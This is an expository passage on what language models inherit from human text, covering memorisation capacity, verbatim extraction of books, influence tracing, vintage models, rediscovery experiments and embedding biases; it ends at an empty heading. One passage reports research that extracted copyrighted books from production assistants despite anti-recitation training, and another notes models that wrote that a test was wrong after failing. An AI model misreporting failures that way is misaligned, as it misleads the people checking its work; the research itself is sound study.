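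A model that completes a passage correctly may have stored it or worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated the two by first training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂(2,048) = 11 bits and each string carried 704. If a model's total penalty on a string fell from 704 bits to 204 after training, it must have stored 500 bits of that string.

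Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings and gave each model larger and larger sets. The total rose until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the ceiling only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits on average.

With ordinary text, a model can predict a good deal of a passage without having seen it. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model that had learned general patterns from far more text:

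memorised bits = reference model's penalty − tested model's penalty

If a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the tested model, the tested model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the tested model encodes the sentence in no fewer bits than the reference model, the amount memorised is zero. A correct multiplication would usually add little to the total, because the reference model could also work out the answer.

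Models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When the corpus grew beyond that point, they retained less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store every passage separately has to rely on what the passages have in common. The blind participants' inferences about animals suggest that forgetting may have a similar benefit for people.

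The capacity figure allows a rough calculation for a larger model. Take 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text, the size of talkie, a model trained only on old writing:

capacity: 13 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 47 billion bits

text: 260 billion tokens × 4 bytes × 1 bit per byte ≈ 1,040 billion bits

share: 47 / 1,040 ≈ 4.5 percent

The model could keep about a twentieth of the text word for word, and would have to compress or drop the rest. In practice it would keep less, because it also has to store grammar and other general patterns. The calculation assumes 4 bytes per token, which is typical of English. It also assumes that once a good model has learned the general patterns, it needs about one bit to specify each byte of a new text, which a computer stores as eight bits.

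The least certain assumption is that 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model hundreds of times larger than those Morris and colleagues tested on random strings. They call their measurement a lower bound because better training might store more, but they also cite a lower, earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with a different set-up. At that rate, the 13-billion-parameter model could keep about 1 percent of its text.

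Other models are trained on much more text per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which by the same calculation could keep about one part in 2,000 of its training text. So most text cannot be kept word for word, even if the capacity estimate is somewhat off.

A capacity of 47 billion bits is also nearly 50 times Landauer's estimate for a person. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Landauer inferred his from what people remember after limited exposure, while Morris and colleagues trained their models on the same strings repeatedly. Still, such a model could learn less than a person from each sentence and yet end up with more inherited facts.

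### Which passages survive

The amount a model retains varies greatly between texts, which an average does not show. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average, 50 times in a row.

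Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It reproduced the whole *Harry Potter* book almost exactly when started from "Mr. and Mrs. D", and most of the differences were in formatting. By contrast, less than half a percent of Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* was recoverable.

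A model could complete a passage correctly by guessing, without having memorized it. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and trained on enough text, their models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained, and the models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce only a few passages from one such book, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, which it could have learned elsewhere.

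Repetition in the training data is probably the main reason models retain some texts. Ma, Domingo and colleagues reconstructed all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens in *Memorization* (2025). They also found that models retain more of popular books, which websites are likely to copy and quote more often. Training choices matter too. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about half of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba memorised 4 to 6 percent.

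These tests can also miss what a model has stored. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 percent when given 800. People, too, often remember a verse only after hearing the one before it. Tests that require an exact match can also miss text that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but about an 86 percent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

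Developers train commercial assistants to avoid reciting books, but this training does not remove the stored text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long passages of some books from leading assistants of 2025, though most of their attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

Most of the text a model retains word for word is therefore text that people have chosen to repeat, such as scripture, speeches and bestsellers. A model can retain a frame without retaining the exact wording, just as a doctor can know what a textbook teaches without being able to recite it.

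### Estimating a document's influence

Removing a document and retraining the model would measure that document's contribution directly, but doing this separately for millions of documents would take too much computation. Researchers instead estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

The calculation begins by asking how the model's parameters would move if the document counted slightly more in training. On its own, the document pushes them in the direction that makes its text more probable. The rest of the corpus resists this push, and most strongly where a change would spoil the model's predictions of many other documents. The last step is to work out whether the resulting movement makes the answer more probable:

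influence = −(gradient of the answer's log-probability) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the document's penalty)

H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the corpus rises as the model's parameters move away from their trained values. If a model had only one parameter, the document's gradient was −2, the answer's gradient was 3, and H was 4, the influence would be −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so the document would make the answer more probable. If H were ten times as large, at 40, the influence would be only 0.15. For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

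In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. A factual question might be "What is the tallest mountain in the world?" The mathematical ones involved doing simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving an equation.

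Factual answers depended more on particular documents than mathematical answers did. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found at least some of the necessary steps somewhere in the 5 million documents, but not among the most influential ones.

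The mathematical answers relied instead on documents that show how to solve such problems. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included some that explained the method in code or formulas, such as a JavaScript program for finding the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, even though the numbers differed. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern.

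The model inherits reasoning as well as facts from human text. People worked out the formula for a slope and wrote it down. The model inherits that formula from many documents and the height of a mountain from fewer, but only the formula lets it answer questions that no document contains. This is close to what Lupyan and colleagues expect of a learner that has acquired general concepts from language.

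Ruis and colleagues examined only five million documents, a small sample of the training data, so they may have missed the most influential documents for the mathematical questions. They consider this unlikely, because the documents they did find were clearly relevant and a model should hardly need rare documents for simple subtraction. They also left out the examples used in post-training. The tasks were elementary, so the result may not extend to long proofs or to judgments about people.

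To check the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a smaller set of training examples and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. The scores therefore partly reflect the documents' causal effect on accuracy, though this test did not cover the original pretraining.

### Searching for matching text

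OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built, takes a simpler approach that can cover a model's whole training corpus. It searches 3.2 billion documents for exact copies of phrases in an answer. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. Searching for matches to a typical answer takes about four and a half seconds. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each.

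In one example, a model's statement about the Space Needle in Seattle matches a web page that a user can open and check. In another, a line from a story the model wrote in the style of Tolkien, "I'm going on an adventure", also appears in fan fiction about hobbits. When the model solved a problem from a difficult mathematics contest, one step of its calculation appeared word for word in its post-training data. The model might have produced that step by applying the formula rather than by copying. Liu and colleagues warn against treating any match as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

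A search for exact matches can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. The changes broke long matches into short pieces that many programs share, so the original no longer came first in the results. Paraphrasing would break up matches in prose the same way. If a model learned from one writer to describe a house as an investment, then described a different house that way in new wording, the search might find no match.

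Influence functions can in principle detect that kind of dependence on training text, but they give low scores to pages that repeat what many others say. They therefore work least well for the widely shared assumptions that make up much of a frame.

Even a correct trace goes back only one step. Whoever wrote an influential page on slopes probably learned the formula from a teacher or a textbook, though another model may have written the page.

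## Training experiments with parts of human knowledge removed

The most direct way to find out what a model inherited is to remove some human knowledge from its training text and see what the model can still work out. One way is to train a vintage language model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date. This should exclude all later ideas, so researchers don't have to identify every passage that might reveal one.

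Few results from this method are easy to interpret, for two reasons. Later text tends to get into the old corpus, so a model that seems to make a discovery may have been trained on a description of it. Vintage models are also small, partly because little old text exists in digital form, so a model that fails may be too weak to use what it inherited.

### A model with no text from after 1930

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation.

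The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but many of the questions were about things nobody knew in 1930. When the researchers dropped those questions, the gap shrank by about half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and working with numbers, so a model can apparently acquire those abilities without any text written since 1930.

The rest of the gap need not reflect missing ideas, because the twin also had cleaner text and a different mix of subjects. Software has to transcribe old pages from scans, and it makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on transcriptions from conventional software learned 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

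Unfamiliar style can also lower a vintage model's score. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, with some of the questions rewritten in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The score of their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, rose from 36 to 40 percent, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66 to 54 percent. Talkie's score hardly changed, so style probably explains less of its gap.

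Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to program without having read about digital computers. They showed vintage models a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. One of the examples encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Ciphers of this kind are much older than 1930, so the model could have inherited the idea that decoding reverses encoding, then applied it in a notation it had only just seen. This is a small example of the recombination that Lupyan and colleagues expect from a learner with many concepts. But every correct program was either a single line or a slight change to one of the examples, and models trained on the web did far better.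 The vintage models' scores rise slowly with model size.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but do not appear to have done so by early December. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is about a quarter of the amount used to train OLMo 2, and the total amount of text written before 1931 is fixed.

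### How later text gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his legislation, although he was first elected in 1932, after its training text was supposed to end. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later knowledge can get in through a modern introduction to an old book or a recent document catalogued with the wrong date.

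Luo and colleagues traced two such leaks in TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. About 98 percent of its 54 billion tokens come from books in Harvard's libraries. The catalogue may list a journal or series under the year it began, so later volumes can pass the filter. One leak was the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which probably came from a volume of a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The other, in an earlier version of the model, was information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that started in 1789.

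To measure leakage more systematically, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. They used Google's Gemini to judge the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard did not require the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events known, relaxed |
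|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column is only weak evidence against leaks, because the test is not very sensitive. By the strict standard, talkie failed on about two thirds of the events from before its cutoff, many of which its training text presumably covers. It could also fail to recall leaked events that still affect its other answers. For the smallest models, finding no leaks is almost no evidence that there were none.

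In a second test, which does not require the model to recall anything, Luo and colleagues, like Levine and colleagues before them, measured how improbable a short description of an event is under the model. The measure is the training penalty in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. For talkie, the average rose from 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.61 for later ones. A modern Llama model showed no such rise over the same years, so the cutoffs are real, though imperfect.

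Post-training can give a model modern habits even when its corpus contains no modern facts. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to answer questions using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rate talkie's answers, and adjusted talkie towards the answers Claude rated highly. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but a smaller version of talkie began writing in "listicles", the numbered lists common on websites, after this training. The last stage used conversations between talkie and another version of Claude.

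TypewriterLM's developers tried to avoid this problem by using answers taken from documents written before 1914. Apart from common function words such as "the", an answer could contain only words that appeared in its source passage. This rule kept out modern vocabulary but not every modern influence, because Claude wrote some of the questions and an AI judge helped choose which answers to keep.

### Inheriting an outlook

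A vintage model could lack later facts but still have modern assumptions, or it could have the assumptions of its period but know very few facts. The model in *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) may be an example of the second kind. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained it on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, most of them British and more than a third parliamentary or legal. They then compared how it and BERT, a language model trained on modern text, represent fifty words associated with civilisation and empire. TimeCapsule placed "progress" near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while BERT placed it near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

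TimeCapsule answered no questions about historical events correctly by Luo and colleagues' strict standard. It may still have learned to associate progress with empire because thousands of documents repeat that association, while only a few give the date of any one event. The BabyLM models, trained on about as many words as a child hears, similarly learned common grammar but little about the world. A small model may therefore inherit part of a frame before it can recall much of the knowledge that usually goes with it.

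The comparison with BERT is weak evidence for this because the two models differ in design as well as in the age of their training text. Grigorian and Yaghoobian also report that TimeCapsule links "time" with "factory" 2.1 times as strongly as BERT does, but the numbers inside two separately trained models have no common scale, so the ratio is hard to interpret. A model with the same design, trained on modern text, like the one Levine and colleagues trained, would provide a fairer test.

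Grigorian and Yaghoobian also gave TimeCapsule words for later inventions. The model continued a prompt about a computer with a description of an enlarged and diseased lung. In their interpretation, it connected "computer" with calculation, then with statistics of illness and death, and finally with the lungs. They regard such mistakes as evidence of how the period's concepts were related. But the model may instead have drifted into medical prose, which makes up about 7 percent of its corpus. Their explanation would be more convincing if, across many continuations, "computer" regularly led to medical statistics and an invented word did not.

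Experts can find it hard to tell TimeCapsule's writing from genuine Victorian writing. Two literature scholars read ten passages it had generated and ten genuine ones. One scholar identified all the generated passages, while the other mistook four of them for Victorian writing. Each also judged four or five of the genuine passages to be machine-made. This suggests that the model captures the style of the period, but it is only limited evidence about the model's beliefs.

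Ranke-4B comes in several versions, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no instruction can remove a modern model's knowledge of how events turned out. A historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement has the same problem, because they can't forget the war that followed. The paper claims that its models reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgments of a period more reliably, but gives no measurements to support this. Comparing versions with different cutoffs would be a good way to test this claim. If the 1946 version expressed different views about war from the 1913 version, the most likely reason would be the text written between those years.

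Even a model without leaks would not have the outlook of a whole society, because it learns from people who wrote for publication and whose work libraries kept and scanned. In TimeCapsule's corpus, masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones five to one. A model also combines the outlooks of different generations. TypewriterLM, trained on text from 1700 to 1913, described a train as carriages drawn by a locomotive but a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values are especially hard to find, because someone has to prompt the model to express a view and then judge which period the view belongs to.

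### Rediscovering modern physics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which an AI system must independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Silver and Sutton would expect a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date to fail without new observations.

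Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. The science writer Philip Ball describes the attempt in "The Einstein test", a 2026 article in *Nature*, and 张 (2026) summarises it for a Chinese newspaper in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?"). Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe then, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed because they sounded like physics but mainly imitated the phrasing of old texts.

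Success here depended on how closely an answer resembled the later theory, which is a loose standard. The idea that light consists of particles goes back at least to Isaac Newton, so a sentence about separate pulses could come straight from old books. Some answers will also come close by chance if a model makes enough attempts. A stricter test would ask for a consequence that separates the new idea from the old ones. On Einstein's account, each quantum carries an energy proportional to the frequency of the light:

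energy = h × frequency

Here h is Planck's constant. If this is right, faint violet light can free electrons from a metal even when bright red light cannot. A model that had really worked out the idea should be able to predict this without being told.

For relativity, Hla also gave the model a hint that no physicist had before 1900, Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. A passenger who feels pressed to the floor cannot tell whether the cause is gravity or the lift accelerating upwards. Einstein had this idea in 1907 and it led him to general relativity, so the model started with one of the hardest steps already done.

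Modern ideas may also have influenced the answers. Luo and colleagues, who tested what seems to be the same model under the name GPT-1900, note that its post-training used answers that modern language models wrote freely. This makes the few promising replies less impressive. The failures are not very informative either, because a model with about 3 billion parameters that can recall only one historical event in eighteen would probably do poorly at modern physics even if its training text explained it.

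In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Tom Zahavy argues that a better model would not solve the problem. He divides discovery into three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its starting assumptions, because deduction has to start from assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from those assumptions, but thinks it cannot come up with them itself. He suggests that a system would need a model of the physical world where it could try things out, much as Einstein imagined the lift.

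This account of how Einstein reasoned is plausible, but it does not show that language models can't do the same. Einstein also drew on inherited ideas, including a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had developed decades earlier, so his leap could have been partly a recombination of existing ideas. Researchers disagree about how well models can recombine ideas. In 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture made by the mathematician Paul Erdős about eighty years earlier. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

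### Changing the frame more than the belief

The history of astronomy offers a more manageable test, because Copernicus mostly rearranged concepts that astronomers already had, such as planets, orbits and a moving Sun. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes two experiments with writings from before Copernicus, such as those of Aristotle and Ptolemy.

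De Bernardis first trained a very small, 110-million-parameter model on 2,851 general books from which filters had removed passages about modern astronomy. He then trained a copy of this model further, mostly on the old astronomical texts. Both models completed 112 unfinished sentences 15 times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the completions. The first model mentioned a moving Earth in 8.3 percent of its completions, and the copy did in 5.7 percent.

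These mentions are weak evidence that the models formed the idea of a moving Earth independently. The filters may have missed some passages, and the ancient authors also discussed the idea. Ptolemy, for example, argued against the Earth's rotation. Most of the completions were only partly coherent, and neither model produced a consistent account of a moving Earth.

Unexpectedly, the further training on astronomy also made the model less likely to place the Earth at the centre, which it did in 1.9 percent of completions, down from 3.3 percent. The share of completions with no clear position rose from 41 to 55 percent. Phrases such as "it seems" and "according to" also became more common, so the training changed the model's output to match the old scholars' cautious style more than their doctrine.

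The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a much more capable model that had already learned modern astronomy. De Bernardis trained it further on the same old texts, for either 500 or 1,000 steps, and collected 560 completions from each version. Claude Haiku recorded each completion's stance and frame separately. The stance was whether the completion put the Earth at the centre (geocentric), had the Earth moving or the Sun at the centre (heliocentric), or took no clear position. The frame was the kind of explanation it used. A premodern explanation might involve celestial spheres or epicycles (small circles whose centres move along larger ones), while a modern one might involve planets orbiting the Sun.

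| Share of completions | Original model | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern frame | 30.9% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric stance | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric stance | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Geocentric, among premodern | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric, among premodern | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Heliocentric, among modern | 68.7% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

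The model used the premodern frame about twice as often after the extra training, but within that frame it was no more likely to put the Earth at the centre. Almost no geocentric completions occurred outside the premodern frame, so the overall share is roughly the product of two numbers:

original model: 0.309 × 0.243 ≈ 7.5 percent

after 1,000 steps: 0.654 × 0.235 ≈ 15.4 percent

If only the frame had changed, the second result would have been 0.654 × 0.243 ≈ 15.9 percent, so the change of frame accounts for the whole increase in geocentric answers. Comparisons of completions for the same sentences are consistent with this. Between the original and the 1,000-step version, 141 of the 560 completions changed from a modern to a premodern frame, and 9 changed the other way. Only 19 changed from heliocentric to geocentric, and 2 changed the other way.

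The frame and stance of a single answer can also differ. The retrained model, asked to complete a sentence about why the Sun appears to move through the zodiac each year, gave the Earth's motion as the cause but continued in the style of an old treatise. Before any extra training, the original model sometimes described spheres turning around the Earth, mostly when the prompt was about astronomy or was worded as the start of a statement. It had inherited both the abandoned frame and the current one, and the wording of a prompt could bring out either.

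De Bernardis's conclusion that the training left the stance within each frame largely unchanged is only partly right. Among premodern completions, the heliocentric share fell from 12.7 to 2.2 percent, and most of that drop was matched by a rise in completions that took no clear position. The stable figure for the modern frame is also less reliable than it looks, because it is based on few completions. After 1,000 steps, only about 15 of the 560 completions were heliocentric, so if two thirds of the modern completions were heliocentric, there were at most about 22 modern completions.

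The labels are not fully independent either, because the definition of a premodern frame includes machinery that geocentric astronomers used. When De Bernardis checked this with stricter definitions, the premodern share rose from 23 to 56 percent, while the geocentric share within it stayed at 32 to 33 percent. This makes the main result more credible, though the same AI judge applied both sets of labels. The paper also gives the original model's premodern share as 35.2 percent in one place, but only the lower figure is consistent with its other results.

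One author did this work, using one capable model and one small set of texts. The prompts imitated old scholarly prose, which probably made the premodern frame more likely. The statistical test in the second experiment treats all 560 pairs as independent, although each prompt supplied five of them. The shift of frame would probably remain significant under a stricter test, since there were 141 changes in one direction and 9 in the other, but the smaller changes in stance are less certain. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other subjects, such as medicine before the discovery of germs, to learn how general the pattern is.

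### Reinventing known algorithms

The second astronomy experiment did not remove any knowledge, so the retrained model may still have contained all its modern astronomy. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress specific knowledge in models that had already learned it. They chose 20 well-known algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving a type of problem). Euclid's algorithm, for example, repeatedly takes remainders to find the largest number that divides two others. For 252 and 105, the remainders are 42, 21 and 0, so the answer is 21, the last remainder before 0.

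Training a new model on data that never mentioned an algorithm would have cost too much, so the researchers used unlearning instead. They repeatedly asked a model about one algorithm and rewarded it for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, on average, 90 to 96 percent of the models' answers to test questions gave no sign of the suppressed knowledge.

Next, Zhao and colleagues gave each model programming problems that required the missing algorithm. A program had to pass a set of tests within a time limit that slower methods would exceed. The model could run its code, and after a failure it received comments from a second copy of itself. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a description of every step. The table gives the average success rate, with the number of algorithms the model recovered at least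 once in brackets.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10 of 20) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6 of 20) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11 of 20) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints. Most were difficult, but one is simple to describe. It finds which candidate has more than half the votes in a long list while remembering only one name and one number. The number goes up when the next vote matches the name and down when it does not, and whenever the number reaches zero, the next vote's name replaces the old one. Together, the three models failed 384 times to find this algorithm. When told the steps, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded every time and Gemma in 87.5 percent of attempts.

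The models could therefore use the method but not find it. Lupyan and colleagues describe the same difference between learning and inventing in their discussion of number words, and this difference is what makes inheritance so useful to people. But the unlearning process may have exaggerated it. The process rewarded the model for not mentioning an idea, which could also have made the model less likely to pursue that idea when solving a problem. Step-by-step hints would largely overcome this avoidance by supplying the idea.

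Zhao and colleagues think their success rates probably overestimate true reinvention, because unlearning leaves traces that could help. This is reasonable, but unlearning can also damage a model's general ability, which could lower the rates. Gemma scored 82 percent on a mathematics contest before unlearning, 46 percent after unlearning one of the nine unrecovered algorithms, and 53 percent after unlearning another. The two Qwen models lost much less general ability on average and failed on the same nine, so damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failures.

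In another test, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact and only prevented them from writing an algorithm's name. They included two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Average success across four models fell by 23 percentage points, although scores on general reasoning tests stayed high. The effect was large for some difficult algorithms and small for simple ones such as Euclid's. The name seems to help a model retrieve the method, which would fit the idea that words give access to inherited abstractions.

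More attempts did not seem to widen the range of ideas. Without comments on their failed programs, the models tended to write less in each round and sometimes gave up or wrote that the test was wrong. With comments from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking raised its success rate from 20.5 to 36.6 percent but still recovered only 10 of the 20 algorithms.

The experiment shows that small models depend heavily on inherited methods, but it does not show that people depend on them less. Zhao and colleagues did not test programmers who had never learned the algorithms, and most such programmers would probably fail the harder problems too. The results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026, some of which have solved problems that no person had solved.

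### Orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also learn from observations with no human explanations at all. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the movements of planets in many simulated solar systems, all of which followed Newton's mechanics. The model learned to predict orbits, and the researchers then examined whether it had acquired the law behind them:

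force = G × (mass of one body × mass of the other) / distance²

Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter, and the constant G is the same everywhere. According to 张, the model instead produced a different, incorrect law for each solar system.

A model can predict orbits well without learning the right law, because most orbits repeat. It can continue the curve a planet has already traced, much as an astronomer could predict eclipses from old records without knowing about gravity. The rule it learns from one solar system may then be useless in another. Similarly, the students in Lille improved a wheel they only partly understood.

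Vintage models, by contrast, inherit centuries of scientific concepts but can't make new observations. Newton had both inherited concepts and observations to work with. He could start from Johannes Kepler's mathematical description of the planets' paths, which Kepler had worked out from observations. The orbit model had no such description and no concept of force, and its training rewarded accurate prediction whether or not one law explained every system. Mullainathan suggests judging such models on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as their accuracy. He also thinks a model will need to combine human knowledge, real-world data and skill with mathematical objects to make discoveries like Newton's.

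## Human biases in models, and the training stage at which they arise

Unlike the orbit model, which had no human concepts or prejudices to inherit, a model trained on ordinary text can acquire both, because writers reveal what they like and fear as well as what they know. Researchers found signs of this in simple word statistics years before chatbots became common, and have since tried to work out whether a model's biases come from pretraining or post-training.

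### Associations in word statistics

Psychologists often measure unstated associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they pair words on a screen. Princeton University's *Biased bots* (2017) explains that people respond much faster when pairing concepts they find similar. For example, most people pair "rose" with "love" faster than with "filth".

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016; final version 2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, looked for the same associations in text. They used GloVe, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that occur near it in a large collection of web pages. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

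One of their tests compares 25 flowers with 25 insects, using 25 pleasant words such as "caress" and 25 unpleasant ones such as "filth". Each flower and insect gets a score:

score = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

effect size = (average flower score − average insect score) / standard deviation of all 50 scores

If the flowers averaged 0.06, the insects −0.03 and the standard deviation was 0.06, the effect size would be 0.09/0.06 = 1.5. The researchers did find an effect size of 1.50, out of a possible 2. They repeated the test with other groups of words from earlier experiments on people:

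| More pleasant group / less pleasant group | Effect size in text | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| European American names / African American names | 1.41 | 1.17 |

The associations run in the same direction in both columns, but the scales differ because one column reflects differences between words and the other reflects differences in response times.

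Associations with names can affect hiring. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested most of the same names in GloVe and found that the European American names were closer to pleasant words.

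GloVe's lists of numbers also contain accurate information, such as the proportion of women in different occupations. Word statistics alone don't distinguish this information from prejudice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice as bias that does harm, so in their view no algorithm could identify it without knowledge of the society it affects.

These results show that a learner could pick up human associations from text alone, but not that people do. Someone may dislike wasps, for example, because one stung them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest treating exposure to language as the default explanation of how prejudice spreads between people, which other explanations would have to improve on. This is reasonable for the résumés, since the employers had no experience of the applicants, but the employers could also have formed the association by watching how others behave.

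### What survives retelling

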